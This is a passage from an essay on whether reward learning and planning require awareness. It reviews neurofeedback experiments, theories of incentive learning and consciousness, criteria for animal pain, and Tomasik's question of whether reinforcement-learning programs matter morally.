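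Cherkaoui tried to do both with 16 people, again using decoded neurofeedback. For one participant, the target might be the pattern of brain activity that goes with seeing cars. Over three days, as dots drifted across the screen in one direction, she earned money when her brain activity resembled this pattern. She then learned that choosing dots moving in that direction cost $5. Finally, she chose between a picture of a car and pictures from two other categories.

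If the training had only given cars a stored value, a participant whose target category was cars should now prefer them. If she had unconsciously linked cars with the dots, she should avoid them because the dots had become costly. A successor representation could also produce this avoidance without simulating anything. Participants chose the target category 51.6% of the time, which is no different from chance. They also guessed which category had been their target no better than chance, so they were apparently unaware of it.

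This tells us very little about unconscious planning. People's choices varied so much that the true average could be anywhere from about 36% to 67%. Five of the sixteen chose the costly dots more than half the time, so they seem not to have learned the part of the task they could see. Participants also had trouble producing the target pattern, and their scores were reliably above the 50% baseline only on the last day of training. Even if both kinds of learning worked, they could cancel each other out, because the rewards should make people like cars more and the costly dots should make them like cars less.

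A better experiment might hide the links between events but leave the events visible, since people respond poorly to masked cues. Participants could do a memory task in which certain pictures tend to follow others, without being told about the pattern. The experimenter would then reveal that one of the later pictures is worth money and immediately ask them to choose between two of the earlier ones, leaving little time to update stored values before the choice. To rule out a successor representation, some participants would instead learn that one picture now led somewhere else. Afterwards, everyone would say which picture follows which and rate their confidence. If people who could only guess at the links still chose the right picture, they would have used a model they weren't aware of having. The experiment would not test whether they could do the same with a reward or a cue they had never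 noticed.

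## What theories say awareness adds, and what reward learning shows about other minds

No experiment has measured both planning and awareness well in the same people, so claims about what awareness contributes rest partly on theory. The four most relevant theories differ on whether simple reward learning needs awareness and on what awareness would add to planning.

### Pleasure as a message to the planner

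Dickinson and Balleine's theory is meant to explain incentive learning, in particular why a hungry rat has to taste a food before it will work harder for it. They propose that two systems in the rat hold different information. One regulates the body and responds to hunger, thirst and illness. The other stores the information that pressing brings pellets and can plan, but has no direct access to what the body needs. Pleasure connects the two systems. A pellet tastes better to a hungry rat, and the planning system then records that pellets are worth more.

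For example, suppose a woman eats mussels on holiday and is sick that night. By morning she has developed an aversion to mussels, but she doesn't know it yet and still plans to go back to the restaurant. She takes one mouthful, feels disgusted, and stops wanting to go there. (The theory itself grew out of some misadventures with food in Italy, according to *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*.)

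In this theory, feeling matters when the planner learns what something is worth, but not afterwards. The woman can decide against mussels next year without feeling disgust. Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025) point out in *The value of consciousness* that the theory also doesn't count simpler kinds of instrumental learning among the functions of consciousness.

The theory could be tested with a drug that made a familiar drink more rewarding, but so slightly that nobody noticed. People who had already learned to press a button for the drink would have it with the drug, without needing to press. Later they could press the button again, but no drink would come. If they pressed more than people who had drunk it without the drug, their planning system would have learned what the drink was worth from a reaction they didn't feel, and the theory would be wrong.

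Even if pleasure carries this message, it might do so without being felt, because the planner's equation needs only a number for the outcome's worth. *For a science of layered mechanisms* asks why, if pleasure is so necessary for pursuing goals, engineers' models of goal-directed systems work without it. One can accept most of Dickinson and Balleine's theory and still raise this objection. *In search of a principled theory of the 'value' of knowledge*, for example, also treats pleasure as a signal that a state, perhaps one the animal reached by accident, is worth pursuing in future.

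An engineer can write the number directly into the planner's memory, but an animal's brain has to get it from the body. This explains why a rat needs a signal from its body, but it doesn't explain why the rat has to feel that signal.

Pleasure is probably not the only signal either, because rats that are short of salt seek out a taste linked with it without having to taste salt again first. The forum post *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes an apparent contradiction between a result of this kind and Dickinson and Balleine's. The two may be compatible if bodily needs act directly on responses to cues but not on learned actions.

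When animals discover that a food with a new taste is good or bad for them, their liking for the taste changes much less than their motivation to get it, according to *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*. A planner that learned only from pleasure would therefore underestimate the change in the food's value.

### Learning without a fixed limit

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose "unlimited associative learning" as a sign that a kind of animal has evolved minimal consciousness. An animal with this ability can learn about new combinations of stimuli and movements and then build further learning on them, so there is no practical limit to what it can associate.

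Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that open-ended learning requires an animal to tell complicated stimuli apart, combine information that arrives at different times, hold it in working memory, revise its value, and select what deserves attention. They think these abilities together mark the transition to consciousness. An animal that shows open-ended learning presumably has them all.

A combination counts here only if the animal has to learn it as a whole. Suppose that food follows a red circle or a blue square, but not a red square or a blue circle. A learner that stores a value for each colour and each shape, and adds them up, can never master this, because

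(red + circle) + (blue + square) = (red + square) + (blue + circle)

The left side is the total value of the two pictures that bring food, and the right side is the total value of the two that don't. These totals are always equal, so the learner can't value both pictures that bring food above both that don't.

One way to build on earlier learning is second-order conditioning, in which something that has come to predict a reward acts as a reward itself. A rat might learn to pull a chain because this turns on a light that predicts food. Mason and Lavery describe how to test whether such learning requires awareness. If it does, as Ginsburg and Jablonka propose, people should be unable to learn a sequence of actions for a reward they can't perceive, or a new action that produces only a hidden cue for reward. A rat's spinal cord, severed from the brain, might learn to associate a touch with a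 shock, but it should not then learn to avoid the touch.

The monkeys that learned where to look when a signal for juice appeared in their blind field are already an awkward case, though they may have learned from the juice itself.

A more general problem is that very simple programs can do some of this. The value rule produces second-order conditioning when value spreads back from a pellet to earlier steps. A program can also easily solve the problem with the coloured shapes by storing a separate value for each of the four pictures. Such a program isn't unlimited, since 20 features with two versions each would give it over a million combinations to store. But animals have limits too, and it's hard to say how far an animal's learning must extend before it counts as unlimited.

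Even if researchers agreed on that, they would need evidence that this kind of learning goes together with consciousness. They can check this in people, who can report what they experience. For other animals, they have to rely on the argument about the set of abilities, which will not persuade someone who thinks a brain could have all those abilities without consciousness.

### Awareness as a help rather than a requirement

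Shea and Frith doubt that any task strictly requires consciousness. They compare consciousness to arranging books by subject and author, which makes many searches easier, though a patient reader could find the same books on a disordered shelf. In their view, consciousness mainly makes it easier to combine kinds of information that the person hasn't often used together. For example, a driver might hear that a concert has just finished and work out that the road past the concert hall will be slow.

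They separate the information a person uses from the process that uses it:

| | Automatic process | Deliberate process |
|---|---|---|
| Information she is not conscious of | Type 0 | Perhaps nothing |
| Information she is conscious of | Type 1 | Type 2 |

Learning from rewards that follow an unseen cue would be type 0. The driver who sees a junction and turns out of habit is using type 1, and a driver who works out another route is using type 2. Shea and Frith put planning in type 2 because people plan less when they have to do something else at the same time, as we would expect if planning is deliberate.

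The empty box would contain deliberate reasoning about things the person is unaware of. It has to be empty if deliberate reasoning is a series of conscious steps, but a few cases might turn up if awareness only makes reasoning easier. Researchers could look for them by giving people a second task, such as counting tones, while they respond to a masked stimulus. If the counting interfered with their response, some processing of unseen information would be demanding in the way that deliberate reasoning is.

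The reward-learning part of the theory has less support now than it did in 2016. Shea and Frith relied mainly on the first masked gambling experiment to show that people can learn from rewards with cues they aren't conscious of, but its result later failed to replicate. Their other main example of type 0 cognition, the way people adjust their movements, is better supported but doesn't involve reward.

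It is also unclear whether planning always belongs in type 2. Shea and Frith mention a study in which a second task interfered less with people's planning after a lot of practice. Perhaps planning can become automatic. If so, a person could be conscious of the options and the reward without consciously working out the consequences. But the participants may instead have learned a habit that looks like planning, as the rats in the two-step task may have done.

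The claim that awareness helps but isn't necessary is also difficult to refute, because it is compatible with people succeeding at any task without awareness. To test it, an experimenter would need to check whether a task gets harder when people lose awareness but keep the same information, and masking usually reduces both.

### Rewards that have to be felt

The theory proposed by Moncoucy and colleagues gives feeling a larger role than the other theories do. No animal can directly measure how much an action will help it survive and reproduce, so it needs something to stand in for that information. They think this was the original function of pleasant and unpleasant experience. Thirst, for example, signals that the body lacks water and pushes the animal to drink.

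In their view, such a signal becomes an experience only when certain other systems in the brain can use it, for example to learn preferences. The animal can then start to pursue experiences for their own sake. People eat sugar for its taste when they don't need the energy, and some jump off cliffs with a parachute for the thrill. Moncoucy and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law in economics, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

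Unlike Dickinson and Balleine, and unlike Ginsburg and Jablonka, they count simple instrumental learning among the abilities that depend on consciousness. Their evidence is the work of Skora and colleagues, which they think shows this "rather decisively" in humans. They conjecture that this is because an animal has to feel rewards to make full use of them in controlling complex behaviour over longer periods.

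The evidence doesn't support this conjecture, because Skora and colleagues hid the symbols but not the rewards. Each gamble also took one response and gave an immediate result, so the gambles weren't complex or extended.

If the conjecture is right, nobody could learn a new and complicated task from a reward too weak to notice. The missing experiment described earlier would test this. The finding that former heroin users worked for tiny doses of morphine is weak evidence against the conjecture, because they already knew how to press the lever.

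Moncoucy and colleagues have better evidence from pain. Patients with pain asymbolia can say where they are hurt, but they don't mind the pain and don't protect themselves in the usual way, so their injuries can get worse. This suggests that the unpleasantness of pain motivates people more than the bare sensation does. But the brain damage that removes the unpleasantness also disrupts the processing that produces it. That processing might be what normally motivates people, whether or not they feel its result.

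The argument from sugar has the same gap. Suppose an animal had a reward signal for sugar that it didn't feel, and sugar then became plentiful. The animal would overeat just as people do, because the signal would keep rewarding it after the extra food had become harmful. So the fact that people pursue things that are bad for them doesn't show that they have to feel the reward.

Moncoucy and colleagues reply that we sometimes pursue the experience itself. If a man buys a concert ticket because he remembers how the last concert felt, it would be hard to explain his choice without mentioning that feeling. This seems right for the man, but it is much less clear for a rat pressing a lever. Moncoucy and colleagues accept that their claims are mainly about humans and that some other species might do the same things without consciousness.

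### Behaviour that shows little about feeling

An animal's willingness to work for a reward does not prove that the animal enjoys it. *Consciousness at sea* reports the philosopher Jonathan Birch's view that a pleasant experience itself contains a command, roughly to get more of it. The same paper describes Walter Veit's view that pleasure and pain evolved as a common currency for choosing between actions. A rat that puts up with the cold to reach tastier food has to compare two very different things, and feelings would let it compare them.

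Weighing cold against food requires only a common scale. If the cold has a value of −0.3 and the food a value of +0.5, the total is positive and the rat goes for the food. This calculation doesn't require the rat to feel the cold or enjoy the food.

Mason and Lavery take a stricter approach to evidence of this kind. They look at four groups that they assume to be without the relevant experience, namely plants and single-celled organisms, spinal cords cut off from the brain, decerebrate mammals and birds, and people who are unaware of a stimulus. If any of these can do something, they argue, then doing it is not good evidence that a fish feels pain. This rules out a surprising amount:

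| Behaviour | Example that Mason and Lavery give |
|---|---|
| Moving away from harm | A paramecium, which has only one cell, jerks backwards from an electric shock |
| Reacting less after an anaesthetic | A mimosa plant reacts less to a lit match after someone sprays it with lidocaine |
| Apparent distress | Decerebrate chicks make "distress calls" when they are cold |
| Telling two things apart | A vine coils around other plants more readily than around itself |
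| Learning what predicts harm | A paramecium learns to jerk backwards when it feels a vibration that came with shocks |
| Adjusting a response to avoid harm | A rat's severed spinal cord learns to keep a leg raised |

Some researchers list many such behaviours in fish and argue that together they are convincing. Mason and Lavery reply that adding up responses doesn't help when those responses are equally consistent with feeling nothing.

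This follows from the standard rule for weighing evidence:

new odds that the animal feels pain = old odds × (chance of the behaviour if it feels pain ÷ chance of the behaviour if it doesn't)

If a behaviour is just as likely in an animal that feels nothing, the part in brackets is 1 and the odds don't change, even after ten such behaviours.

However, the two chances can differ even if some unfeeling things show the behaviour. Suppose that every animal that feels pain protects its wounds, but only half of those that don't feel pain do. The number in brackets is then 2, so seeing a fish protect a wound should double the odds that it feels pain. Three independent behaviours like this would multiply the odds by 8. So Mason and Lavery's examples show that a behaviour isn't proof of feeling, but it could still be evidence.

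That evidence would be hard to use in practice. Researchers have no agreed list of animals that feel nothing, so they can't count how many of those animals protect their wounds. The behaviours may not be independent either, since one simple circuit could produce several of them. Mason and Lavery's rule is logically too strict, but it is a reasonable safeguard against counting the same weak evidence many times.

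They also rely on assumptions that some people reject, such as the idea that a mammal needs its cerebrum to be conscious. And the four groups don't all count against the same behaviours. The paramecium and the mimosa show that a nervous system isn't needed to react to harm, but neither can tell us anything about a rat that works for food. (Other researchers have also failed to replicate an experiment in which pea seedlings seemed to learn that a breeze predicted light.)

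### Signs that might be better

Mason and Lavery think that some kinds of reward learning are more promising. One is learning arbitrary new actions, which fish can certainly do. Researchers have trained Siamese fighting fish to swim through hoops for the chance to display to a rival, and goldfish to bump a lever for food. Many farmed fish learn to operate their own feeders.

In another experiment, goldfish saw a pair of lights that signalled either a shock or safety, depending on whether they matched. The fish learned to jump over a hurdle to change the lights to the safe signal. If Ginsburg and Jablonka are right about second-order conditioning, this would be good evidence that the fish felt the shock as unpleasant.

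Goal-directed action is another candidate. Mason and Lavery quote Paul and colleagues, who consider it possible that goal-directed learning requires consciously felt rewards even if other forms of learning don't. Researchers could look for goal-directed action with the devaluation test, or by blocking an animal's usual way of getting a reward and seeing whether it finds another. For instance, a rat that normally presses a lever with its paw might use its mouth instead.

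The proposal fits well with Dickinson and Balleine's theory, in which a planner relies on feeling to determine what to aim for. *Animal emotion* goes further and describes a definition based on this role, in which an emotion is a state through which a change in a reward's value comes to influence the actions an animal has learned to get it. A hungry rat that presses harder only after it has tasted the food would have an emotion by this definition, but we would still have to ask whether the rat feels it.

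An animal could also use reward learning to report on its own state. In drug research, a rat might get food for pressing one lever when it has an alcohol hangover and another when it doesn't. Rats trained this way also chose the hangover lever during morphine withdrawal and after an eight-hour shift in their daily cycle, similar to jet lag. Other rats learned to press a certain lever after being given a drug that causes anxiety, and they also chose it when they met a cat. So the rats weren't just detecting a particular chemical.

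Here the food teaches the rat how to answer a question about the state it is in. This is clever, but the rat might be like a blindsight patient who guesses correctly without any experience of what he is guessing about. Mason and Lavery suggest requiring at least 90% correct answers, because unaware people and decerebrate pigeons seem to manage 60% or 70% at best. They would also penalize mistakes and let the animal decline to answer.

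These changes would help, though none would be decisive. Unaware people may do badly because masking leaves them with weak information. An unfelt state with strong effects on the brain might be easy to detect, and an animal could then pass the 90% mark without feeling anything. An animal can also learn to decline to answer when declining has been rewarded.

### From people to other animals

Mason and Lavery want to test these signs in people first. If people can't learn a new action from a reward they don't notice, then perhaps a fish that learns a new action must notice its rewards too. This step has a serious problem, because an ability that needs awareness in humans may not need it in another species. People need light to avoid the furniture in a strange room, but a bat can do so in the dark, so seeing a bat avoid a chair doesn't show that the light is on.

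The inference is stronger when the two brains work in similar ways. Rats and people share much of the anatomy involved in reward, and their common ancestor may have had it too. If people needed to feel rewards to plan, that would be some reason to think rats do as well. It would be a much weaker reason to think the same of an octopus, whose brain evolved separately.

Even if people can learn something without being aware of the cue, it also doesn't follow that an animal could learn it without being conscious at all. A person who doesn't see a masked symbol is still conscious. She is awake, understands the instructions, and wants the money. Shea and Frith describe an experiment in which people combined sights and sounds that they weren't conscious of, but only after they had practised consciously with similar ones. An animal that had never been conscious of anything couldn't have had that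 practice.

Mason and Lavery acknowledge this problem, but point out that their argument doesn't depend on the human experiments alone, since severed spinal cords and plants can do many of the same things. This is a good reply for simple responses like withdrawing from harm, but not for arbitrary new actions, where unaware people are the main source of evidence and an unconscious success would matter most.

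Birch suggests a way to proceed despite this uncertainty. He would assume broadly that consciousness does something for cognition, without committing to a detailed theory of what it does. Researchers could then look for groups of abilities that people use more easily when they are aware of a stimulus, and test whether an animal has those abilities too. If it does, consciousness might be the best explanation. This approach is close to Shea and Frith's view, and it doesn't depend on finding a task that is impossible without awareness. But the conclusion could still be wrong if another species had a different way of making the same tasks easy.

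People can decide how to treat animals without settling whether they are aware. Of 43 published responses to a paper arguing that fish don't feel pain, 83% took no firm position on whether fish feel pain. Mason and Lavery are also uncertain, but they treat fish as sentient because if fish can suffer, ignoring it would cause great harm. This precaution is reasonable, but it doesn't add to the evidence that fish feel their rewards.

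### Programs that learn from reward

Computers can also run the value rule, so if learning from reward were enough for feeling, many programs would feel something. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) accepts a weak version of this conclusion. He thinks that sentience comes in degrees, and that these programs deserve a very small amount of moral concern because they resemble, in a simplified way, brain processes that matter to an animal's welfare.

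Tomasik distinguishes learning from pleasure. In the value rule, learning depends on the prediction error, and the reward is a separate number. After training, a monkey's dopamine neurons respond to the cue that announces juice and not to the expected juice, but for people most of the enjoyment comes from drinking. So he thinks that if anything in the program corresponded to pleasure, it would more plausibly be the reward than the error.

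Even then, it's unclear which rewards would be pleasant. Suppose that a program has to balance a pole for three steps. It gets 0 for each step with the pole up and −1 for each step with the pole down. An engineer could add 2 to every reward, so that the program never gets a negative number:

| What the program does | Original rewards | Rewards with 2 added |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the pole up for two steps | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 |
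| Keeps the pole up for one step | 0 − 1 − 1 = −2 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |

The first row is better by 1 either way, so the program should learn the same behavior. Tomasik finds it absurd that such a change could turn suffering into happiness. The sign would matter if the program could end the game early, because it would then try to escape negative rewards, but he doubts that this alone should determine whether the program is suffering or happy. He considers whether suffering might instead consist of trying to avoid something, but a program that tries to keep a pole balanced is also trying to avoid letting it fall.

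This makes it hard to infer feelings from a learning rule. We could know every number in the program and still not know whether it was enjoying itself, suffering or feeling nothing.

Tomasik sees more signs of consciousness in planners than in reactive programs. A program with a model of the world represents what would probably happen if it took a certain action, and can calculate the risk of a bad outcome. A reactive program only stores a value that already reflects that risk. A planner's model might also come to represent the program itself, which he would count as rudimentary self-awareness. But he considers the difference one of degree, and he calls some of these signs trivial.

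His estimate of how much the programs of 2014 mattered is openly speculative. He suggests that a fruit fly, with its 100,000 neurons, might matter thousands of times more per learning update than a program, though he admits he made up that ratio. A computer could run thousands of updates in the time the fly takes for one, so the programs on a student's laptop might matter about as much as one insect.

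Moncoucy and colleagues reject even this slight concern. They accept that a simple program can maximize its reward, but they deny that the reward matters to the program beyond changing what it does. They think a conscious being must also be sensitive to its own internal states, which lets it care about what it senses. For the same reasons, they consider large language models unlikely to be conscious.

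Tomasik had already considered a requirement of this kind. He imagines a program that smiles when its "mood" variable is "happy" and cries when it is "sad". This program responds to its own internal state, but he wouldn't call it conscious to any appreciable degree. Moncoucy and colleagues would presumably agree, since they also require systems that evaluate, remember and compare what the animal senses. But these are all functions, and a more complicated program might perform them too. Their argument therefore works best against simple programs, and they would need to say more about what caring involves to rule out every program.

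Tomasik's own view has the opposite problem, because it's hard to see where his concern should stop. He imagines an old woman who can no longer learn from reward but can still talk about her experiences. He would care about her as much as before, so he doesn't think a being has to be able to learn in order to matter. He then considers other things that act as if they had goals, including database software and proteins, which fold in a way that minimizes energy. He suggests that their moral weight might be minuscule. Someone who finds it absurd to give a protein any moral weight will want a stricter criterion than resemblance to goal-seeking.
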